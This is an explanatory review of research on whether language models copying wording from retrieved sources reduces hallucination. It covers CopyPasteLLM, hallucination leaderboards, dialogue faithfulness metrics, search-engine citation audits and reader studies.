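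Copied text is also easy to check, because a reader can search the source for it. Checking a paraphrase means understanding both texts and comparing them, even when the model cites a passage, because the passage may not support the claim. Long and colleagues therefore treat the copied words themselves as the evidence.

They focus mainly on medicine and law. In a conference presentation of the work, Long points out that a wrong dose can kill a patient and that rewording a contract can change its meaning, and calls copying "a safety necessity" in such fields. People with rare diseases often consult a model without a doctor's help, and may be unable to tell whether its answer matches its source.

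Long and colleagues say they aim to reuse as much of the source's wording as possible while keeping the answer fluent and relevant to the question.

### The correlation in RAGTruth

The idea came from a pattern in RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators marked the unsupported words in model responses. Its question-answering part has 839 questions, each answered by six models. Long and colleagues measured the coverage and density of every answer and plotted them for each model. Models that copied more, and in longer runs, had fewer unsupported words.

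This is weak evidence that copying reduces hallucination. Long and colleagues plot the pattern but give no correlation coefficient. There are about 5,000 answers, but the comparison is between only six models, and with six points a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The models also differ in other ways. A model that is better at following instructions might both stay closer to the source and hallucinate less.

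Comparing sentences gives stronger evidence. Pham and colleagues found far fewer errors in RAGTruth's copied sentences than in its authored ones, but this doesn't show what happens when a model is made to copy more. Long and colleagues tested that directly, first with prompts and then with training.

### Three prompts for copying

The strictest prompt, CP-Order, has the model extract every relevant sentence exactly as written and list them in the best order, without adding any words of its own. CP-Link also lets the model write transitions of up to 15 words between the copied sentences, with an optional introduction and conclusion.

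CP-Refine uses two roles. A writer drafts an answer, and a reviewer suggests how to make it more relevant, more faithful and closer to the source's wording. The writer then revises the draft. This continues for at most five rounds, or until the answer reaches 0.99 on the score

copying score = 0.6 × coverage + min(density^(1/4) / 4, 0.4).

An answer can pass only if its coverage is at least 98% and its density is at least about 5.9. Density above 6.6 doesn't raise the score further, so very long copied runs aren't necessary. In the accounting exchange, the human's eight-word answer would pass with a score of 0.995 and the near-verbatim copy with 1, while the short reply beginning "Ah" would fail with 0.79. A passing answer can contain almost no words addressed to the user, but an answer that still falls short after five rounds is accepted anyway.

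Long and colleagues compared these prompts with two ordinary ones: an instruction to answer strictly from the source, and the same instruction with a request for numbered citations. They tested four models with between 7 billion and 671 billion parameters on questions from RAGTruth, FaithEval and the biomedical data set PubMedQA. The table averages their results over all models and data sets.

| Prompt | Support score | Hallucination rating (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
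|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the source | 73.2 | 1502 | 79.9 |
| Answer with citations | 73.5 | 1457 | 25.2 |
| CP-Order | 90.4 | 1545 | 37.9 |
| CP-Link | 84.6 | 1439 | 34.9 |
| CP-Refine | 88.9 | 1557 | 22.7 |

The support score is the average of the scores from two support checkers, MiniCheck and AlignScore. For the hallucination rating, a language model compared pairs of answers, checking for altered facts and false connections between parts of the source. Long and colleagues measure fluency by perplexity, which is how unpredictable the answer's words are to GPT-2.

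The strictest prompt, CP-Order, made answers less fluent. Its perplexity was higher than CP-Refine's with all four models, for example 47.3 compared with 21.0 for Mistral-7B. Sentences taken from different parts of a document often lack the words that would connect them. The comparison with ordinary prompts is less clear. The average perplexity of answers to the plain source prompt was 26.8 with Mistral-7B but 134.8 with Llama-3.1-8B, a difference too large to reflect fluency alone.

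The high support scores are weak evidence of reduced hallucination by themselves, because support checkers tend to accept text that repeats the source's wording. For example, CP-Link's support score was 11 points higher than the plain prompt's, but it scored lower on the hallucination rating, both on average and with three of the four models. The transitions may be responsible, since putting "as a result" between two accurate sentences can assert a cause that the source never mentions. A checker that examines the copied sentences one at a time would miss this error.

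CP-Order and CP-Refine also did better than the ordinary prompts on the hallucination rating, so the evidence that copying helps doesn't come only from the support checkers. However, the judge was also a language model and may share the checkers' preference for familiar wording. Long and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the answers.

### Training on 365 questions

Long and colleagues prompted for copied answers mainly to produce training data. They took 365 questions with their sources: 241 from FaithEval, 108 from PubMedQA and 16 from RAGTruth. DeepSeek-V3, the largest of their models, wrote six answers to each question. It wrote three using the copying prompts, two using the ordinary ones and one from the question without the source.

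They removed responses that scored badly on support, copying, relevance or fluency, and had a language model choose the best of the rest. Where the data set included a correct answer, they added it to the end of the best copied response and added wrong answers to the other copied responses, a step they call "answer stamping". They then used DPO to train smaller models to prefer the best response to each of the others, and named the result CopyPasteLLM.

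Each of the 365 questions produced about five training pairs, for a total of roughly 1,800. Long and colleagues stress that 365 questions is about a fiftieth of the 18,000 samples used by Context-DPO, the strongest earlier method they tested. The number of questions doesn't reflect that CopyPasteLLM also benefited from the answers of a model with 671 billion parameters.

The main test used questions with deliberately false sources. FaithEval's counterfactual part has 1,000 multiple-choice science questions, each with a passage that supports a false answer. A response counts as correct if it picks the answer the passage supports. ConFiQA, another data set, is similar but has three levels of difficulty. The easiest questions depend on a single altered fact, the next take several steps, one of which relies on an altered fact, and the hardest take several steps that all rely on altered facts.

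The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. Accuracy is the percentage of correct choices, and an asterisk marks a data set used in the method's training. The last two columns give median coverage and density when the model wrote out its reasoning.

| Method | FaithEval | ConFiQA, one fact | ConFiQA, one altered step | ConFiQA, all steps altered | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain source prompt | 67.1 | 51.5 | 53.3 | 37.3 | 0.55 | 2.7 |
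| CoCoLex | 69.2 | 48.5 | 53.9 | 36.1 | 0.99 | 50.1 |
| Canoe | 71.4 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 64.5 | 0.55 | 2.7 |
| ParamMute | 68.5 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| Context-DPO | 80.2 | 88.9* | 88.4* | 92.1* | 0.63 | 4.2 |
| CopyPasteLLM | 92.8* | 83.6 | 80.9 | 86.8 | 0.84 | 10.5 |

CoCoLex is a decoding method that favours copying and needs no training. Canoe trains a model on synthetic tasks, and ParamMute suppresses parts of the network that hold factual knowledge. ParamMute's coverage is not very informative because its written answers had a median length of four tokens.

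CopyPasteLLM scored 92.8% on FaithEval, 12.6 points above Context-DPO. Long and colleagues tested it only on the 759 questions it hadn't trained on, but it had trained on 241 others of the same kind. Context-DPO had a similar advantage on ConFiQA, where it scored higher than CopyPasteLLM at every level. With this model, each method therefore outscored the other on the data set it had trained on.

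The results on unfamiliar data are more informative. CopyPasteLLM was not trained on any ConFiQA questions, but it beat Canoe and ParamMute at all three levels of the benchmark. With Mistral-7B, it scored 84.4, 80.8 and 82.5, close to Context-DPO's 84.8, 81.3 and 80.4. Its largest lead on FaithEval was 24.5 points, with Llama-3.1-8B. That lead is less impressive because the only other methods tested with that model were CoCoLex and the plain prompt, neither of which involves training.

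CopyPasteLLM was also more accurate with unaltered sources. Average accuracy on the two multi-step parts of ConFiQA rose from 84.5% to 94.4% across the three models that Long and colleagues trained. On the single-fact part and PubMedQA, where accuracy was already high, it rose from 96.0% to 97.1%.

The improvement depended on how clearly the source answered the question. On PubMedQA questions where annotators agreed on the answer at once, CopyPasteLLM raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9%. Where they had to negotiate the answer, accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and with Llama-3.1-8B it fell slightly, from 46.4% to 44.9%. Long and colleagues expected this, because an ambiguous source may have no sentence that settles the question.

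### What the accuracy results show

Each question in FaithEval and ConFiQA has a fixed answer, so the scores aren't affected by a preference for copied wording, which is the main weakness of support checkers. That answer also conflicts with the model's own knowledge, so it is hard to do well without using the source. CopyPasteLLM's accuracy on these benchmarks is therefore good evidence that training made the models follow their sources more often.

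In the accuracy test, the model had to reply with a single letter and no explanation, so it could not quote. Training on copied answers still changed which option it chose. The accuracy result therefore isn't evidence that quoting prevents distortion.

Long and colleagues also had the models write out their reasoning and checked whether the expected answer appeared in it. On FaithEval, it appeared 37.2% of the time with CopyPasteLLM, 36.7% with Context-DPO and 34.2% with the plain prompt. The differences are much smaller than in the multiple-choice test. This may be because the expected answers are long and the test looks for exact matches, which also explains why all three rates are low.

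The amount of copying doesn't predict accuracy. CoCoLex copied almost every word, in very long runs, but was no more accurate on ConFiQA than the plain prompt. Canoe copied no more than the plain prompt but was about 13 to 27 points more accurate there. Long and colleagues say CoCoLex copies "blindly", while their own model selects relevant passages. If so, the useful skill is finding the right passage, and copy rate is a poor measure of that.

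Answer stamping was essential. When Long and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B without it, accuracy on ConFiQA often fell close to that of the untrained model. The model still mentioned the right answer fairly often in its reasoning, but didn't choose it reliably. Besides learning to prefer copied text, it needed examples that ended with the answer the source supported, which was false for the FaithEval questions.

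Another version used training pairs built from ordinary responses instead of copied ones. It was less accurate than CopyPasteLLM on all three parts of ConFiQA, which suggests that copied examples help. But the CopyPasteLLM procedure stamps answers only onto copied responses, and the paper doesn't say whether the ordinary ones were stamped in this version. If they weren't, the comparison combines the effect of copying with that of stamping.

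### When the source is wrong

On these benchmarks, the correct response is to accept a false statement. This makes sense if a user wants to know what a document says, but it is less useful if they ask a medical question and the answer comes from an unreliable web page. A model trained to follow its source will repeat the page's mistakes, and quoting them verbatim can make them look well documented.

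Long and colleagues list the FaithEval scores of 18 other models, mostly from 2024. GPT-4o chose the option supported by the source 47.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Long and colleagues suggest that larger models are less faithful to the source because they rely more on their own knowledge. But a user who wants the truth could benefit when GPT-4o rejects a false passage. The benchmark can't show whether a model departs from its source habitually or for good reason.

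In their ethics statement, Long and colleagues acknowledge that copying may reproduce biased or incorrect material and recommend human oversight. They also assume that the source contains enough information to answer the question, and leave incomplete sources for future work. Retrieval often returns passages that don't contain the answer. A model trained to build its answers from copied sentences might then quote the closest match when the correct response is that the answer is missing.

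### Does the model rely less on what it knows?

Long and colleagues believe that training changed how much the models trust their stored knowledge. To test this, they had each model answer the same question with and without the source. They examined the most likely next tokens at every step of the answer written with the source.

Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A model would answer "Paris" without the document, but with it, "Mars" and "Paris" might both be among the likely next words. The analysis counts "Mars" as knowledge from the source because the word occurs there, and "Paris" as stored knowledge because it occurs in the answer written without the source. Function words such as "the" are skipped. At each step, the analysis records the highest-ranked word that belongs to only one of the two groups, along with its probability and the model's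 internal representation at that point.

CopyPasteLLM gave more weight to source words and less to words from stored knowledge than the original models did, and its use of source words peaked earlier in the answer. Long and colleagues then plotted the internal representations in two dimensions. Training had hardly moved the representations linked to source words but had moved those linked to stored knowledge a lot. The researchers concluded that training works mainly by lowering the model's confidence in its stored knowledge, not by improving how it processes the source.

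The probabilities don't clearly support this conclusion, since those of source words rose too. The method also identifies knowledge by wording, so a model that has learned to repeat phrases will give higher probabilities to words in the source, whether or not its knowledge of the facts has changed. A two-dimensional plot of such representations can exaggerate or hide differences, so it can't establish a cause.

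ParamMute offers some independent support for the idea that stored knowledge competes with the source. It suppresses components associated with stored facts, and it raised accuracy on the hardest part of ConFiQA from 37.3% with the plain prompt to 81.4%. But it also fine-tunes the model on 32,580 examples, so the improvement may not come from the suppression alone.

Long and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation based on induction heads, components of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely. After the model copies a word from the source, these components direct its attention back to the same place and favour the next source word. On this account, copying "anchors" the model to the source and makes it less likely to produce words from memory. *CoDA* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also proposes intervening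 in a model's attention to encourage copying and so reduce hallucination.

This is close to the generation inertia that Yang and colleagues blamed for recitation in dialogue models. The same process can keep a model on a relevant passage or make it continue past the part the user needs. A model restricted to words from the source can still summarise it falsely, as when one summariser combined a woman's date of birth with her date of death.

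### Quotations with visible boundaries

Long and colleagues describe copied text as its own attribution, but this works only if readers know which words the model copied. CopyPasteLLM's median coverage on Llama-3-8B was 0.84, so about a sixth of the words in a typical answer weren't in copied fragments. Without quotation marks or highlighting, a reader can't tell which words those are.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, an earlier model that solved this by answering a question and supplying a separate quotation as evidence. The quotation appears in a special format, so a program can check that it matches the source word for word. Human raters judged whether the quotation supported the answer, because string comparison cannot establish this. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to choose among sampled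 answers and to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. GopherCite could also decline to answer when the reward model gave its best answer a low score.

This design gives the model less reason to copy text just to score well. The quotation must be exact, but the model still has to give an answer, and the reward depends on how people judge the two together. A GopherCite-style reply to the would-be accountant could address their plans in the model's own words and quote the background sentence underneath.

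*Verifiable by Design* (2024) introduces Quote-Tuning, which uses preference training to teach models to quote from their pretraining data, such as Wikipedia, without a supplied source. The researchers trained Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Starling models on 20,000 prompts from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries. On separate questions, the trained models quoted more, and their answers were more adequate and fluent. The researchers attribute part of the benefit to the quality of Wikipedia, which human editors have carefully revised.

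Quoting more doesn't always make writing worse. CP-Order's answers were less fluent because they joined sentences from different places, while a model quoting a well-edited encyclopaedia can reproduce longer passages that already read well. But these quotations come from the model's memory, so the result doesn't show how well a model would select sentences from an unfamiliar document or how it would use them in a conversation.

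### How leaderboards score a system that only copies

Public leaderboards also give developers a reason to favour copying. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-augmented generation software, ranks language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported content. For the first edition of its *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023), a support checker scored summaries of 831 short documents, mostly from CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4 had a hallucination rate of 3.0%, and the worst model 27.2%.

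Vectara answered "Absolutely" to a question in the page's FAQ about whether a program that copied and pasted from the original would score 100%. It explained that the leaderboard measures consistency with the source, and that the quality of a summary needs a separate evaluation. This describes the score fairly, but someone choosing a model from the ranking might not realise that a three-line program could come first. On news articles, a program that copied the first three sentences would even produce reasonable summaries.

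Nearly two years later, Vectara replaced this test with one that uses more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Under the new prompt, the model must use only the information in the passage, make no inferences and keep the summary to at most 20% of the original's length. The checker scores each summary from 0 to 1, and those below 0.5 count as hallucinated.

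The length limit prevents a model from copying a whole article but still lets it copy a fifth of one. A program that copied a few complete sentences would satisfy the prompt and should have a hallucination rate near zero. The instruction not to infer may also encourage models to stay close to the original wording, since even a correct inference would break it.

Vectara deals more directly with refusals. A model could lower its hallucination rate by declining to summarise difficult articles, so the leaderboard also reports the percentage of articles each model summarised. Its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles. The leaderboard reports average summary length too, but Vectara's description of the scoring includes no measure of copying.

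This makes the rankings hard to interpret. When Vectara introduced the new test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. The larger Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. The small model may summarise more accurately, or it may copy more and infer less. Comparing each model with a control that copies the same amount, as Ladhak and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

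*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that both specialised checkers and general language models still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. It presents a second Vectara leaderboard, FaithJudge, in which human annotations guide a language model's judgements. This should catch more errors in paraphrases, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because even an accurate judge would accept copied sentences.

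Copying would be easy to measure, since coverage and density require only the article and the summary. Vectara published the summaries behind its 2023 ranking, so anyone can calculate both for those models. The articles in the newer test are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but means only Vectara can publish the figures.

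## What copying costs conversations and readers

Coverage and density measure how much a system copies, but not whether copying makes its answers worse for readers. Researchers can find that out by asking people to rate the answers. The ratings are hard to interpret because a copied answer can disappoint a reader in several ways, and a single score often combines them.

A copied reply may not answer the question. *PICK* (Wilie, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks how old the footballer Thierry Henry is. The source text begins with his date of birth, 17 August 1977. The system replied with most of the rest of the sentence, which says that Henry has retired from playing, was a forward and now helps to coach Belgium's national team. The reply leaves out the date of birth, which the user needed, but has a knowledge F1 of 0.91. The system had also generated "He was born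 on August 17, 1977", which has a knowledge F1 of 0.22, but didn't choose it.

A copied response may be tedious or unnatural even when it contains the answer. In one conversation, a user who has just learned that the first American football game took place on 6 November 1869 asks which teams played. The system repeats the whole source sentence, including the date and a remark about the rules, so the user has to find "Rutgers and Princeton" among 30 words.

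Other answers lack synthesis, meaning they list the relevant facts without drawing a conclusion from them. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had GPT-4 answer whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The version made of four quoted sentences described one director as Argentine and the other as British, but it did not include the answer, "no".

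### Scores that favour unsupported copies

Automatic scores can hide these problems and make a copied reply look more accurate than it is. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) built BEGIN, a benchmark for testing such scores. They trained four dialogue systems, based on GPT-2, T5 and BART, on each of three collections of conversations: Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU_DoG and TopicalChat, in which people discuss facts from Reddit, Wikipedia and news articles.

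Three annotators labelled each of the systems' 12,288 replies as fully supported by the source, not fully supported, or generic (for example, "I don't know about that"). By majority vote, 23.5% of the replies were fully supported, 70.1% were not fully supported and 6.4% were generic.

Dziri and colleagues then compared each reply with its source using BLEU, ROUGE-L, token F1 and three scores based on language models, including BERTScore. They also used Q², which generates questions from a reply and checks whether the source gives the same answers. Supported replies had a higher median than unsupported ones on all seven measures.

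The results changed when Dziri and colleagues divided the replies by density. On every measure, unsupported replies that copied long runs scored higher on average than supported replies that reworded the source. Among replies with little copying, only Q² clearly separated the supported from the unsupported. Dziri and colleagues plotted the score distributions without giving averages, so the exact size of these gaps is unknown.

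Among classifiers trained to assign the three labels, the highest precision, averaged over the labels, was 50.5%. Individual annotators reached 96.4% when compared with the majority label, though that figure is probably somewhat inflated because each annotator's vote counted towards the majority. When replies copied the source, the classifiers were better at recognising supported ones and usually worse at recognising unsupported ones.

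When sources were long, supported replies scored nearly the same as unsupported ones. This happened in CMU_DoG and TopicalChat, where source texts average 215 and 271 words, compared with 27 in Wizard of Wikipedia. Generic replies had a lower median score than unsupported ones, so a system that admitted ignorance would tend to score below one that made something up.

A developer who relied on these scores could therefore reject an accurate paraphrase and choose a copied sentence with an invented detail. BEGIN's annotators judged only whether the source supported a reply, not whether the reply suited the conversation, so the benchmark provides evidence about the scores but little evidence about what users want.

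### Rating relevance separately

Wilie and colleagues asked people about both faithfulness and relevance. Their method, PICK, has a model generate several replies and chooses the one with the highest combined score for the two. It measures faithfulness with knowledge F1 and relevance with FED, which rates a reply by the probability a dialogue model assigns to certain prewritten follow-up remarks.

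Crowdworkers rated replies to 100 conversations on a scale of 1 to 4. The ordinary replies in the table are the ones that beam search ranked first.

| Replies | Faithfulness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ordinary | 2.26 | 1.48 |
| GPT-2, chosen by PICK | 2.49 | 1.86 |
| T5, ordinary | 2.51 | 1.87 |
| T5, chosen by PICK | 2.56 | 2.01 |
| Humans | 2.64 | 2.09 |

PICK significantly improved every measure except T5's faithfulness. Replies can therefore become more faithful without becoming less relevant, although relevance fell slightly when Rashkin and colleagues used control codes.

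The rating instructions make the faithfulness scores harder to interpret than they appear. To earn the top mark, a reply had to be supported by the source and also convey most of its information. In the instructions' example, a user asks which Elvis Presley song is the other speaker's favourite, and the reply says that Presley was born in Tupelo, Mississippi, and moved to Memphis when he was 13. The source supports all of this, but the reply loses a mark because it doesn't mention that his family moved too. It is also rated "somewhat relevant", although it ignores the question. Raters who followed this example would have given higher faithfulness marks to replies that copied more, and some credit for relevance to replies that didn't answer the user.

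Wilie and colleagues also counted replies that directly copied the source. With GPT-2 on familiar topics, the rate was 24.3% for ordinary replies and 36.1% when they ranked candidates by knowledge F1 alone. Adding the relevance score reduced the rate to 15.5%, while knowledge F1 fell only from 81.1 to 80.4. This suggests developers can avoid many complete copies with almost no loss of overlap. Wilie and colleagues think users would find direct copies rigid and unlike human conversation, but they didn't ask raters to compare the rankings.

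Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *Reason first, then respond*, divided the work between two models instead. In their system, Knowledge to Response (K2R), the first model reads the conversation and writes a piece of relevant knowledge, and the second uses both to write the reply. Expert annotators judged replies to 100 turns from Wizard of Wikipedia. K2R hallucinated in 7% of its replies, compared with 16% for a retrieval-based model that wrote its reply in one step. However, the annotators found only 53% of K2R's replies engaging, compared with 66% for the other model. With 100 replies per model, each difference is only about two standard errors.

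Copying may explain why K2R was less engaging. In automatic tests, its replies had an average token F1 of 76.4 with the knowledge its first model wrote, so the second model was probably repeating much of that text. Adolphs and colleagues also trained a version that takes a number from 0 to 10 indicating how much to rely on the knowledge. Changing this number from 10 to 0 lowered the overlap from 66.8 to 37.9. They didn't report human ratings at different settings, so it is unclear whether less overlap would have made the replies more engaging.

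Very short extracts can be unsatisfying too. Adolphs and colleagues compared K2R, which puts the answer into a full sentence, with a question-answering model that gives bare answers, such as "2014" when someone asks when the Dallas Cowboys last won a playoff game. Crowdworkers found K2R more engaging in 66.9% of comparisons and more knowledgeable in 66.1%. Yet the bare answers were correct 46.7% of the time, compared with 39.0% or 46.3% for K2R, depending on how it selected its reply. The crowdworkers seem to have treated a longer answer as a sign of knowledge.

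### Search engines in 2023

Copying has also been a concern in commercial products. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, tested four services that wrote answers with citations to web pages. They collected answers to 1,450 queries from each service in February and March 2023. Annotators rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that an answer was helpful and informative. They also checked whether each citation supported the sentence it accompanied, and copied out the supporting sentences from the cited page. Citation precision is the share of citations that supported their sentence. The last column compares the services' sentences with the supporting sentences.

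| Service | Citation precision | Usefulness | BLEU with supporting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

Precision and usefulness had a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains this, because copied text usually agrees with the cited page but may not answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution that were supported by its citations but largely irrelevant.

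The example is clear, but the correlation is weak evidence for the explanation because it comes from four averages, and the usefulness ratings differ by only 0.28 points. The correlation between BLEU and usefulness, calculated from the same table, is −0.86, but only −0.25 without Bing Chat. The services also differed in many other ways. For instance, citations fully supported only 11.1% of YouChat's statements, compared with 58.7% of Bing Chat's, so YouChat's high usefulness rating may reflect confident answers that raters couldn't easily check.

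Across question types, however, average precision and usefulness were both higher when a suitable passage existed. They were 76.1% and 4.59 for Google queries that had a passage-length answer on Wikipedia, and 72.3% and 4.43 for the other sets of questions, which included essay topics and debates. A service that stays close to its source may therefore do well on a factual query and badly on an essay question.

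### What readers dislike about quoted answers

Worledge and colleagues compared quoting and rewording more directly. They had GPT-4 answer 480 questions with quotations from web pages, joined by as few other words as possible. GPT-4 then rewrote each answer in several ways. The paraphrase had to keep all the information, while the condensed version could leave things out and draw conclusions. A freer version could also add information. Thirty-one annotators rated the answers, and the ratings for both fluency and usefulness rose as the answers moved further from quotation.

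The usefulness rating covered whether an answer addressed the question, was concise and had a suitable style. To separate these criteria, Worledge and colleagues examined up to 40 quoted answers of each type that had not received the top rating. The table shows how many had each fault, and some had more than one.

| Type of question | Too long | Unsuitable style | Facts without a conclusion | Missed the answer in the source |
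|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 37.5% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| The same, explained to a third-grader | 43.6% | 71.8% | 7.7% | 12.8% |
| Questions needing several steps | 62.5% | 0% | 52.5% | 2.5% |
| Medical advice | 80.0% | 0% | 8.0% | 4.0% |

The most direct evidence is for tedious wording. Excessive length was the most common fault in three of the four types, and style was the main problem in the fourth. The evidence for missing synthesis is also direct, but it comes mostly from questions designed to need several steps. Failing to answer the user was less common here, and better evidence of that problem comes from dialogue, where Yang and colleagues' annotators found replies more coherent when models copied less.

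Only some of these faults come from verbatim wording. On multi-step and medical questions, paraphrases were no more useful than quotations, and only condensed answers did better. Paraphrases averaged 60 words, quoted answers 57 and condensed answers 33. Paraphrasing therefore didn't shorten answers or supply missing conclusions. It did help third-graders by replacing terms such as "bicameral" and "synodical". Training that penalises only copied runs might reduce unnatural wording but still produce long answers with no conclusion.

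Even so, between 69% and 81% of the quoted answers sampled had the top usefulness rating, depending on the type of question. These were deliberate quotations, with quotation marks and citations, so readers might react differently to text that a model copied without marking it as a quotation.

Worledge and colleagues found that annotators took over 40% longer to check a sentence from a paraphrase than one from a quoted answer. Quoted answers also had fewer faulty citations, with 3 among 1,383 compared with 23 among 998 in condensed answers. All three were quotations taken out of context. In one, GPT-4 quoted as fact a statement about property rights in India that the page had given students to evaluate in a multiple-choice question.

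Worledge and colleagues recommend quotation for work such as legal research, where lawyers need the exact text and draw their own conclusions. In their survey of 200 people, those who had used both search engines and chatbots preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, partly because they could see where the information came from.

Raters don't always prefer rewording in other settings either. Labellers in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment gave high ratings to summaries that mostly copied whole sentences. In Pham and colleagues' study, people who compared whole answers showed no clear preference between the researchers' method and the original model.

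### Whether readers check their sources

There is no known study from 2025 or 2026 in which readers compared copied and reworded answers from current commercial assistants. But recent research shows how people use sources, which affects how much easy-to-check quotations help them.

Few people seem to check sources. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest rates of any platform, at about 22% for hovering over sources and 12% for clicking on them. Satisfaction was still high, even for systems with less accurate references.

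Citations can also increase trust without supporting the answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though they may have checked because they already had doubts. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed about 12,000 votes on answers from search-based models and found that the number of citations influenced people's preferences even when the cited text didn't directly support the claims.

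Neither experiment tested quotations. If people respond to quotations as they do to citations, a copied passage could make an answer seem more reliable to readers who never check whether it supports the conclusion. How often a model cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, cited at least one source in 85% to 98% of their answers. The correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, which is not significant for six models.

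The largest recent audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), examines whether the summaries Google generates above its search results are supported by the pages they cite. Of 98,020 claims, 4.1% conflicted with the cited pages, and the retrievable text of those pages didn't address another 7.0%. Copied text and accurate paraphrases can both avoid these faults, so the figures don't measure how much Google's system copies.
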